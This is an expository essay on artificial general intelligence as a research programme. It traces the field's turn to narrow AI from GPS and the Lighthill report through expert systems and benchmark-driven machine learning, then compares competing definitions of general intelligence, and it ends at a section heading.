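# Artificial general intelligence as a research programme after the turn to narrow AI

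## How AI turned from general to special-purpose systems, and where the name AGI came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is machine intelligence that can learn and act across very many domains, as a person can. Its usual opposite is narrow AI, a system built or trained for one task or domain, such as a chess engine or a spam filter. The name AGI came into use only in the early 2000s, but the aim dates from the 1950s, when the field of artificial intelligence began as an attempt to reproduce the general abilities of the human mind in a machine.

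From the 1970s on, most AI researchers moved from general-purpose to special-purpose systems. This shift, the narrow turn, had both technical and financial causes. A minority kept working toward general intelligence, and in the 2000s some of them renamed that goal artificial general intelligence (AGI) and set up a conference and a journal for it.

### The original goal and the General Problem Solver

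The phrase "artificial intelligence" comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, a funding proposal dated 31 August 1955. In it, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten men, based on the conjecture that people could, in theory, describe learning and everything else that makes up intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They listed seven problems, including using language, forming abstractions, networks of artificial neurons, self-improvement and creativity, but no industrial or military applications. They thought the main obstacle was a lack of good programs rather than of fast machines, and they expected a significant advance on at least one of the problems within a summer.

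The best-known early attempt at the general goal was the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon presented in Paris in 1959. They meant it both as a working program and as a theory of how people solve problems. Its central method was means-ends analysis, which Nilsson (2010) explains with an everyday example in his history of the field, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*.

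A boy called Sammy is at home and should be at school. The program compares the present situation with the goal and computes the difference, which is Sammy's location. It then looks for an operator, an action that reduces that kind of difference, and finds driving. Driving requires a working car, but the car's battery is dead. The program starts a second copy of itself to solve the smaller problem of getting a working battery. The second copy finds its own operator, calling a mechanic, which requires a phone number that is available. The mechanic comes, the second copy finishes, the first resumes, and Sammy gets to school.

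The procedure is called "general" because nothing in it is specific to cars or schools. But for every new kind of problem, a person had to supply a table of the differences that might arise and the operators that would reduce them. Much of the intelligence in the example is in that table, because someone has already worked out that a dead battery calls for a mechanic. GPS solved some logical problems and puzzles. According to Nilsson, it did not last long as a program or as a theory of human thinking, although it had many descendants.

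Even a good table would not have been enough. Where several operators might apply, a program of this kind has to try alternatives, each of which leads to more, so the possibilities form a tree. If every node has *b* branches and the solution lies *d* steps down, a program that generates the whole tree to that depth must produce *b*/(*b* − 1) × (*b*^*d* − 1) nodes. Because the depth is in the exponent, a modest increase in the solution's length greatly multiplies the work. The table below applies this formula, which Nilsson gives, to a machine that generates a billion nodes a second, far faster than any computer of the time.

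| Branches per node | Depth of solution | Nodes | Time at a billion nodes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 88,572 | less than a thousandth of a second |
| 10 | 20 | about 10^20 | about 3,500 years |
| 4 | 20 | about 1.5 × 10^12 | about 24 minutes |
| 4 | 40 | about 1.6 × 10^24 | about 50 million years |

The first row is a toy problem of the sort that early programs solved, and the second is one that Nilsson considers only modestly difficult. The third row shows the effect of a heuristic, a rule of thumb that steers the search away from unpromising branches. Cutting ten branches to four makes the search much smaller, but it still grows exponentially with the length of the solution, so doubling that length makes the problem impractical to solve again. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. The Dartmouth proposers had foreseen the difficulty, since one of their seven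 problems was how to measure the size of a calculation, given that trying all possible answers in order is inefficient.

Search could still work despite the combinatorial explosion. The formula describes exhaustive search, and a program may find a solution much sooner, or settle for a good solution instead of the best one. In 1996 Richard Korf and a co-author found optimal solutions to random instances of a sliding-tile puzzle with more than 10^24 positions. A more powerful heuristic for the puzzle made this possible. But heuristics work because they contain knowledge about a particular kind of problem, which was a difficulty for anyone who wanted a general problem solver.

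### The Lighthill report

That same observation was central to the most damaging review that AI had yet received. In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was receiving a growing number of applications for AI funding. McCarthy recounts in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the head of the council, Brian Flowers, turned to James Lighthill, a famous Cambridge hydrodynamicist with no previous acquaintance with the field. Lighthill spent two months on the review. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues), published in 1973, contains his survey and comments from researchers.

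Lighthill divided AI into practical automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and an activity between the two that he called "building robots". He used "robot" broadly to include programs that mimic human abilities in a small artificial world, such as a chessboard or a table top with coloured blocks, and he put general problem solving in this category. He credited automation and brain modelling with respectable if disappointing progress. He thought the work in between was a failure, and without it he saw no reason to treat AI as a single field.

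He argued from the fact that the successful programs relied on human knowledge of their particular subjects. DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer data, did well because its developers had stored as much detailed chemistry in it as they could. Chess programs had reached the level of a good amateur, but they relied on the computer's speed and a scoring function that people had built from human chess experience. Methods that used pure logic without such knowledge ran into the combinatorial explosion. A general-purpose program, "the coveted long-term goal of AI activity", seemed to him "as remote as ever". He predicted that AI would split up over the next twenty-five years, with each part moving closer to its own field of application.

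Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, replied that Lighthill had misdescribed the middle category. He saw it as basic research with its own aim of finding out which mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour and what general principles underlie them. On that view, a slow start is not a reason to stop, and automation and brain modelling would both suffer without the basic research. McCarthy noted that Lighthill named many authors whose work he had consulted but cited no specific papers.

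Both complaints have some force. Lighthill was also too gloomy about particular tasks. He wrote that the recognition of handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach", but computers have long been able to do it. His point about knowledge is harder to dismiss, because it described what had worked up to 1972 and what would work commercially for the next fifteen years. The report had severe consequences in Britain. An overview accompanying its online edition describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among the academic establishment, including the funding body. This lasted almost a decade, until a 1982 research review led to new money under the government's Alvey Programme.

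### Expert systems and the AI winter

In the United States, the lesson about knowledge led to a product called the expert system, a program that holds a human specialist's knowledge, typically as a large set of if-then rules, and draws conclusions from it. A well-known example is MYCIN, a system for medical diagnosis and prescription. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes such systems as "sharply focused on a single task". Knowledge engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down what they knew. The programs mostly used ready-made tactics for the problem at hand rather than reasoning from first principles.

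Confining the knowledge to one domain made this feasible. A team can collect and check a few hundred rules about infections, and they leave the program with few alternatives to explore at each step. But the resulting programs were brittle. Bobrow and colleagues observed that the stored knowledge often carried no indication of its own limits. Nilsson relates a story in which McCarthy told MYCIN about a male patient who had undergone amniocentesis, a test done in pregnancy, and the program accepted the input. Nobody had thought to include the fact that men do not get pregnant, because it is common sense rather than medical expertise. Common sense consists of millions of everyday facts that people pick up without effort, and it has no boundary that would let a team of engineers finish writing it down.

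Companies and governments nevertheless invested heavily in AI in the early 1980s, expecting more than the systems could deliver. Several AI companies closed in the downturn later that decade, which became known as the AI winter. At DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, the budget for basic AI and the Strategic Computing programme fell from $47 million to $31 million between 1987 and 1989. The mathematician Jacob Schwartz, who directed the responsible office in those years, had published an assessment of AI much like Lighthill's. He saw a history of limited success in particular areas, each time followed by failure to reach the broader goals that the success had made seem achievable.

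The boom that collapsed in the AI winter had been largely in specialised systems, yet researchers reacted by narrowing their aims further. Nilsson recalls fewer brave predictions, more work on tools to assist people, and researchers who were satisfied with "adding bits of intelligence here and there" to larger software. He also thinks concern for respectability held people back, because they had made solid progress and did not want to risk it by talking about human-level machines. Sponsors, too, had reasons to prefer modest aims. Hayes-Roth (1997), in *Artificial Intelligence*, held that a field should be able to show incremental progress, and believed that many funders of AI research agreed. A specialised system can meet that standard every year, but it is much less clear what partial progress towards general intelligence would look like, or how a sponsor would recognise it.

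AI also specialised partly because the field grew. In his 2018 essay *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”*, the roboticist Brooks, who took part in several of the splits, recalls that so much new work was appearing that nobody could keep up with all of it. Groups working on common problems, at least twenty or thirty by his count, broke off and founded their own journals and conferences, where reviewers would know the background. This kind of specialisation happens in any successful science and doesn't require a loss of faith in the original goal, and Brooks insists that no such loss occurred in AI.

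### Machine learning and the fixed dataset

Expert systems depended on people to write the knowledge down. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies a procedure by which the program improves from data or experience. This approach is nearly as old as AI. In 1955 Arthur Samuel of IBM completed a checkers program that learned. Nilsson describes how it scored a board position by adding up features such as the number of pieces and control of the centre, each multiplied by a weight. It then looked a few moves ahead and calculated a second score for the same position from the positions that could follow. If the first score was 22 and the second 30, the second was presumably the better estimate, because it took more of the game into account. The program would then adjust its weights so that the position scored, say, 27. Over many positions its scoring improved. In 1962 it beat a checkers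 master from Connecticut, although three years later it lost all eight of its games against two players of world-championship standard.

Samuel's technique foreshadowed an important method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. A neural network, another kind of learning system, consists of layers of many simple units. Each unit combines weighted signals from the layer before and passes on the result, and the network learns by changing the weights. The "deep" in "deep learning" refers to the number of layers and, as Brooks warns, does not imply deep understanding. Large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, came well after the period described here. They are neural networks that developers train to predict text, and usually train further to follow instructions, reason and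 use tools.

From the 1980s on, closer links with statistics and control engineering gave AI more mathematical depth, and Nilsson credits these links with answering some of the earlier criticism. As the links grew, researchers adopted a standard way of measuring performance. They collect a fixed set of examples with the right answers, let a program learn from one part, and count its errors on another part that it has not seen. Anyone can repeat the test and see whether a new method beats the old one, even by half a percentage point. This was an excellent remedy for inflated promises, and it delivered the kind of incremental progress that Hayes-Roth wanted.

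A fixed dataset also fixes the task. If the examples are handwritten digits, a program that reads them slightly worse than another gets a lower score, even if it could also learn to play checkers. So the turn to narrow AI continued under the new methods, for a somewhat different reason. Expert systems were narrow because people wrote each one's rules about a single subject. A learning procedure could in principle be used on almost anything, but researchers trained each system for one task and judged it only on that task.

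### "Eye on the Prize"

Some AI researchers noticed the shift towards special-purpose systems as it happened. In *Eye on the Prize*, an article for *AI Magazine*, Nilsson (1995) recalled that the main goal of early AI had been to build programs with the general problem-solving abilities of humans. Since then, he wrote, the emphasis had shifted to "performance programs", whose competence was limited to highly specialised areas. He did not regard those programs as wasted effort. He claimed that AI was beginning another transition, which would revive the effort to build general programs, and that these would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do.

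A challenge that Nilsson posed the following year suggests how general a system he had in mind. He asked for a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building with no special equipment for robots. It should do, or learn to do, any task that the occupants might reasonably expect from a machine with its sensors and limbs, and it should work for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming. Because the builders cannot foresee the tasks, no collection of performance programs would be enough, however large. The robot would also need a way to choose among the programs and to learn what to do when none fits.

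The article's forecast was early. Two years later, in the most celebrated AI achievement of the time, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and Deep Blue was purely a performance program. The division of labour that Nilsson described is now common, as language models routinely use calculators, search engines and other special-purpose software.

### How the goal got a new name

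Deep Blue was one reason a new name seemed necessary. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that "AGI" caught on among researchers frustrated with the narrowing of their field in the late 1990s and early 2000s. They felt colleagues who trained computers to master single tasks had lost sight of the field's original aim.

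Goertzel spread the term AGI but did not invent it. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. Their working title was "Real AI", which he knew would cause trouble. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but liked the other suggestions less. He had two objections to the existing term "Strong AI". It implies that all other AI is weak, which seemed needlessly insulting to the makers of a program like Deep Blue. It also has a different meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General intelligence" also appealed to him because it recalled the *g* factor, the common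 component that psychologists infer from people's scores on different mental tests.

Some years later, Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on future technologies and their dangers. The two had never met, and according to Goertzel they came up with the term independently. Although Gubrud used the term first, its current use among researchers comes from Legg's suggestion.

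Sources disagree on when the book appeared. Goertzel gives 2005. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field that its author still updates, says the editors started work in 2001 and the book came out in 2006. Wang's date is probably better, since Goertzel seems to be writing from memory and makes a mistake elsewhere. He says he met Gubrud at the second AGI conference, in 2010, but the second conference was in Arlington, Virginia, in 2009, near where both men lived. The 2010 conference was the third, and was in Switzerland.

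Wang, one of the founders of AGI's institutions, reports that calls for research on general-purpose systems reappeared between about 2004 and 2007, both inside and outside mainstream AI. In 2006, around forty researchers attended a workshop on AGI in Bethesda, Maryland. They did not agree on how to define or build AGI, but they shared the view that intelligence should be studied as a whole. Many of them used "AGI" to mean what "AI" had originally meant, and added the letter to distinguish it from work on specific problems. Because the mainstream did not widely accept their view, they started an annual conference in 2008 and the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* in 2009, and also set up a society. They did not break with the mainstream completely, as its main American society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, sponsored the first conference.

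Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time and is now a professor at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Scientific American that the term AGI was "a pejorative". She thought it arbitrarily split researchers into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time on limited aims, although some of those aims, such as game playing, later helped to advance machine intelligence. The AGI community also stayed small. Brooks counted 47 papers in the first ten years of its journal, and about twenty a year at its conference. The *International Journal of Computer Vision*, one of half a dozen major journals in that specialised branch of AI, had by then published 2,080 papers.

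## What researchers mean by general intelligence

The field still has no accepted definition of AGI, and the disagreement affects what people build and how they judge whether it has succeeded. Someone who wants a machine to do human jobs will design a different system from someone who wants a machine that can learn in surroundings no human has encountered.

### Four readings of the "G"

Wang distinguishes four meanings of "general". The naive one is that an AGI can solve all problems. No AGI researcher has proposed this as a goal, though critics have used it to attack the field. In 2007 Wang and Goertzel wrote that they meant a system with "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience", and such a system can still fail at most problems today.

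A more popular definition is that an AGI can solve all the problems that humans can solve. LLMs look like the right path under this definition, and Wang traces many current arguments about LLMs to it. Critics complain that it is too centred on humans and on outward behaviour. Alan Turing raised much the same objection to his own test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He wondered whether a machine might do something that should count as thinking but is very different from what a person does. He thought the objection was strong, but saw no need to worry about it if a machine could pass the test.

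The most mathematical definition is that an AGI can solve all computable problems, which are those that some computer program could solve. An example is AIXI, an idealised agent that exists only as equations. The definition is exact, but AIXI is not computable, so nobody can build it.

Wang's own system, NARS, fits a fourth meaning, that an AGI can *try* to solve every problem it can represent, with no guarantee of success. A person who makes a sensible attempt at an unfamiliar puzzle has shown some generality even if they fail. Wang reports that critics find this meaning vague, and also unintuitive, because such a system may behave quite unlike a human and have different abilities.

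### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter, who had devised AIXI, developed the best-known mathematical definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and looked for common features. They concluded that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed each part of that phrase mathematically.

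An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess. The agent does not need to understand language, because the reward replaces instructions. Legg and Hutter require that the total reward in any environment never exceed 1. The agent's score in an environment, *V*, is the total reward it can expect to collect there.

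The "wide range" consists of all environments that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. Since there are infinitely many, a plain average is impossible and each environment needs a weight. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it on some fixed general-purpose computer, which they call the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string prints it. The complexity *K* of an environment is likewise the length of the shortest program that describes it, and each additional bit halves the environment's weight.

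The universal intelligence Υ of an agent π is then a sum over every computable environment μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

The preference for simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the data. When an intelligence test gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the polynomial 2*k*^4 − 20*k*^3 + 70*k*^2 − 98*k* + 48 also fits all four numbers, and it gives 58. Legg and Hutter regard 10 as the intelligent choice, and they weight environments so that an agent that makes such choices does well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a reason for the formula.

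A toy case with two environments shows how the sum works. Suppose environment A has a complexity of 2 bits and B has 5 bits, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. A generalist earns half the available reward in each, while a specialist earns none in A and all of it in B.

| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score if A has 2 bits and B has 5 | Score if A has 5 bits and B has 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
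| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Specialist | 0 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.25 |

With the original complexities, the generalist wins easily. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have worked and usually repeats the best one. Chess is a fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. They suggest, more tentatively, that a person's universal intelligence may not be that high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

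The last column of the table shows the measure's main weakness. Complexity depends on the reference machine, since a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so changing the machine alters the complexity of everything by at most a fixed number of bits. That hardly matters for a string with a complexity of a million bits, but the shortest programs contribute most to the sum, and a few bits matter a great deal for them. Here a change of three bits is enough to swap A and B, so that the specialist scores higher.

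Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that it can be large. The paper studied a slightly broader version of the measure and proved that any policy a computer can follow comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some reference machine. In the paper's example, the policy of doing nothing scores very well on a machine where one particular environment has a very short program, and therefore most of the weight. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but the rewards stop for good as soon as the agent acts. AIXI, which has the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score almost zero on another.

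Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that the machine and some ordinary computer be able to simulate each other with short programs only moves the problem to the choice of ordinary computer. Each reference machine therefore gives a different ranking of agents, and people have to decide which environments matter before they can use any of these rankings. This is a serious fault in a measure meant to be free of human bias, although it does not undermine the informal definition.

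The measure is also hard to turn into a test because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Legg and Hutter had suggested generating environment programs at random, trying the agent in each, and weighting the results by program length.

### Adaptation with too little knowledge and time

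AIXI can have the highest universal intelligence because the formula puts no limit on how much computation an agent may use. Wang considers such limits essential. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), a survey of definitions and of the companies behind current AI, quotes his 2019 definition of intelligence as the capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources".

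A system's knowledge is insufficient when nothing it has learned settles the question it faces, and its resources are insufficient when it cannot consider everything it knows before it has to act. People are nearly always in this position, but a pocket calculator is not, because it has a complete method for every sum it accepts. Wang does not count its speed and accuracy as signs of intelligence. A system built to his definition has to accept unexpected tasks, give the best answer it can find in the time available, and revise its beliefs when new evidence comes in.

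Legg and Hutter thought the condition about resources was either superfluous or wrong. If limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition need not mention them. If they are avoidable, it would be odd to deny that an immensely powerful computer with unlimited resources was intelligent. They also argued that we do not normally judge intelligence relative to the resources behind it. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller.

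The rat example is a good argument against dividing a creature's intelligence by the size of its brain, but Wang's definition doesn't require that division. It describes the conditions under which intelligence is needed, and those conditions affect the design. A method that works only with unlimited time, such as AIXI in the extreme case, may be useless when time is short. Legg and Hutter call efficiency a key goal of AI, so their disagreement with Wang is partly about whether a definition should describe an ideal or something an engineer could build.

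### Efficiency at learning new skills

A system can also do well without much intelligence if someone has prepared it thoroughly. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that developers can "buy" skill at a task in two ways. They can build their own knowledge into the program, as chess programmers do, or supply huge amounts of training data. He imagines a program that stores situations with the right responses and looks up the nearest match. With unlimited data, it could master any video game. Chollet says a hand-written chess program displays only the engineer's intelligence and has no more of its own than the paper on which a proof is written.

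For Chollet, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He measures it over a chosen range of tasks, taking account of what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how far the final test differs from the training. Roughly, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows about the task before training. In the full version, the intelligence of a system is the average, over all tasks *T* in the chosen range, of

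ω × θ × Σ Pr(*C*) × *GD* ÷ (*P* + *E*)

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value the assessor places on solving it. The sum runs over every course of training *C* that brings the system to that level, each weighted by its probability, so a system that succeeds only sometimes scores lower. Chollet uses Kolmogorov complexity to define the other three quantities as fractions, based on the shortest program that solves the task. *P* is the share of that program which the system's initial state already supplies. *E* is the relevant information the system gains during training, added up step by step, so slow learners accumulate more of it. *GD*, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution program that is still missing, given both the initial system and the shortest program that does perfectly in training.

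Chollet illustrates the last quantity with a program that must label points on a line. In training, it learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is to answer "true" for anything above zero, but this rule fails on a new point, −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Legg and Hutter reward a preference for simple explanations, whereas Chollet thinks a system sometimes has to keep information that the shortest rule would discard, because it may be useful later.

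Suppose two learners reach the same skill on the same task, with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 and priors of 0.1, but one needs experience of 0.2 and the other 0.5. If we set the task's value, skill and probability terms to 1, each learner's score is the generalisation difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience. The faster learner gets 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 and the slower one 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1, though the two might be indistinguishable in use after training.

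Chollet differs most from Legg and Hutter in how he treats built-in knowledge. Universal intelligence favours agents that learn quickly, since they start collecting rewards sooner, but it makes no deduction for knowledge that an agent had from the beginning. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could come very close to AIXI's score by memorising what AIXI would do in the early steps and looking it up. Chollet would give such a lookup table no credit, because his definition requires a system to learn unfamiliar tasks from little data, and adding knowledge of a task does not help.

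Chollet's formula also has faults. It relies on the same uncomputable complexity, and someone has to choose the tasks and their values. Chollet accepts the need to choose because he doesn't believe that intelligence can be general in an absolute sense. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. He therefore measures human-like intelligence on human-like tasks, and presents the formula as a guide for research rather than the only correct definition.

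### Jobs and economic value

These definitions are hard to apply to an actual machine. In 2005 Nilsson proposed the employment test, which relies on something much easier to observe. A machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs that people are ordinarily paid to do, and the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably would measure progress. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, a lecture for Stanford students, Nilsson (2008) presented the test alongside Turing's and showed a sample from a list of more than 1,500 jobs. The sample included computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor.

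*What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, describes the employment test as more demanding than Goertzel's suggestion that a robot should enrol at a university, take classes as a human student would and get a degree. The employment test is certainly broader, but it has a loophole, because a thousand special-purpose machines could pass it between them. Nilsson's earlier challenge, an office robot that had to learn tasks its builders had not foreseen, suggests that he wanted a single system that could learn new jobs.

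OpenAI's 2018 charter similarly defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is higher than Nilsson's because acceptable work is not enough, but also lower because a machine may fail at many jobs if they have little economic value. The definition also uses the plural "systems", so the loophole remains. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI", and would apply it once AI agents could get hired for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

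Fletcher and Khan point out that such definitions do not specify whether the machine has to match the best person at each task, an average person, or someone picked at random. They also describe these definitions as political instruments that draw attention to the abilities a company wants to sell. In an extreme case, described in leaked Microsoft and OpenAI documents, OpenAI could declare AGI only after generating $100 billion in profits. This threshold is useful in a contract but is a poor measure of intelligence, because profit depends on prices, costs and competitors as well as on what a machine can do.

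Small changes of wording can have large effects on forecasts of general intelligence. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare two questions from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Many forecasts have since moved much earlier. The 69-year gap is still surprising, because a machine that was better at every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires businesses to put the machines to use. Whether a machine meets a definition based on work actually done therefore depends on the economy as well as on the machine's abilities.

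### Levels and test batteries

Most of these definitions set a single threshold. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, which instead rates a system on both performance (how well it does its tasks) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do). This distinguishes a system that excels at a few tasks from one that is mediocre at many, which a single number may fail to do. Fletcher and Khan report that the proposal covers cognitive tasks and "metacognitive" ones, such as learning new skills, and favours realistic tasks over artificial ones. They think it leaves open which tasks should count and how to sample them. This is a large gap because a system's generality rating depends on which tasks are included.

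Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took their list from psychology. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To decide what that includes, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which test results tend to go together in large numbers of people. The result is ten domains, each worth 10 per cent:

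- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing new long-term memories
- retrieving them accurately
- vision
- hearing
- speed

Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI if its total score is 100 per cent. They exclude physical skills because they want to measure the mind rather than its limbs or sensors. They also exclude specialised professional know-how, so an AGI in their sense might be unable to do many jobs.

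Legg and Hutter objected in 2007 to using human intelligence tests on machines. The tests assume that whoever takes them is not just a collection of special tricks for answering test questions, which is true of a person but may not be true of a program. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by specifying abilities rather than a fixed set of questions, so that an examiner can make up new ones. Chollet thinks tests of general intelligence should leave out abilities that people acquire through schooling, such as reading and writing, and instead measure the ability to acquire them. On his view, the 30 per cent that Hendrycks and colleagues award for knowledge, literacy and mathematics largely reflects how well developers have prepared the system.

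### A chess engine and an LLM agent

Two examples clarify the differences. The first is a modern chess engine that beats every human player. The second is an LLM agent, which is an LLM with software that lets it run programs, search the web and keep notes. Its developers trained it on a very large amount of text and many kinds of tasks, and its neural network's weights stay fixed while people use it.

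| Definition | Chess engine | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Very low, since it gets almost no reward outside chess | Probably much higher, but nobody can calculate it |
| Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources | Not intelligent, since it cannot take on a task its designers did not give it | Disputed, since it adapts during a task but its weights do not change |
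| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Close to zero, since developers supplied the skill | Unknown until someone tests it on tasks that its developers did not foresee |
| Employment test | Fails | Passes for the desk jobs it can do acceptably, fails for dishwashing |
| OpenAI's charter | Not AGI | Depends on the share of valuable work in which it beats people, including physical work |
| Levels of AGI | Top performance, almost no generality | High generality, with performance that varies by task |
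| Ten-domain score | Close to zero, since it cannot even read the questions | A partial score, with a likely weakness in storing new memories |

The chess engine rates low on generality under all seven definitions, so they agree on what narrow AI is. The agent's ratings differ, for reasons that better measurements would not remove. If it writes an excellent legal brief, that is straightforward evidence of ability under the employment test, however many briefs were in the training data, but for Chollet that number matters a great deal. If the agent has forgotten the client's preferences by the following week, Hendrycks and colleagues would deduct points, though an employer might not care if the agent's notes supply what it needs. Being unable to wash dishes would put the agent short of Nilsson's standard but would not lower its ten-domain score.

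Two people can therefore agree on everything such an agent does and still disagree about whether it is an AGI. If someone claims that AGI has arrived, or that it is far away, others can check the claim only if they know which definition that person is using.

### General and narrow work in practice

Researchers rarely calculate these formulas in their daily work. Three practical matters do more to separate general from narrow projects, and one of them is who chooses the tasks. In ordinary machine learning the developers choose the task before training begins, whereas in a general project the tasks come later, from users or from whatever the system encounters. Chollet accordingly distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are also new to its developers. A classifier may recognise a cat in a photograph it has never seen, but its developers expected it to be given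 more photographs of cats. A robot that can make coffee in a random kitchen has to handle things that nobody planned for. LLMs are much closer to the general side in this respect, since users constantly give them tasks that no developer had in mind.

Another question is whether a system keeps learning after training. The usual practice in machine learning is to train a system, fix its weights and put it to use, so a chess engine built this way does not improve as it plays more games. Legg and Hutter's agents have no separate training period and learn from rewards for as long as they exist. Wang's definition also requires a system to keep learning during use. LLMs are usually closer to narrow systems in this respect. They can use information from the current conversation or from saved notes, but doing so does not normally change the network itself.

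People test the last of these. A narrow test consists of new examples of a familiar task, and even excellent performance on them may not carry over to tasks that differ much. OpenAI's program Five beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Chollet notes that it could play only a restricted version, with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and that within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. Testing a system on many tasks instead of one does not solve the problem if the developers know all the tasks in advance.

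A test of generality has to include tasks that are new to the system's developers, and should preferably measure how fast the system improves at them. Psychologists call tests that measure improvement dynamic. The examiner sets a series of problems and gives feedback after each attempt, and the score depends on how well the test-taker learns. Dynamic tests of people are expensive and can suffer from examiner bias, but Legg and Hutter expected that a computer could replace the examiner when testing machines. Keeping the tasks new is more difficult. Once a test is public, developers can train their systems on it, so its makers have to invent new tasks.

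## The case for a designed cognitive architecture

An ordinary task can require a person to understand a question, remember a fact, picture a scene and decide what to do next. Some researchers conclude that general intelligence comes from many such functions working together, and that the main problem is getting them to fit together. They build cognitive architectures, which are designs of memories, processes and learning mechanisms meant to support every mental task. The architecture stays the same from task to task, while its knowledge comes from programmers, teachers or the agent's own experience.

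Wang calls this the integrated strategy, because the overall design comes first and the modules follow from it. In what he calls the hybrid strategy, people develop the functions separately and connect them afterwards, but the underlying theories and techniques may turn out to be incompatible. The difficulty with the integrated strategy is deciding where one mental function ends and the next begins.

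### Newell's argument about twenty questions

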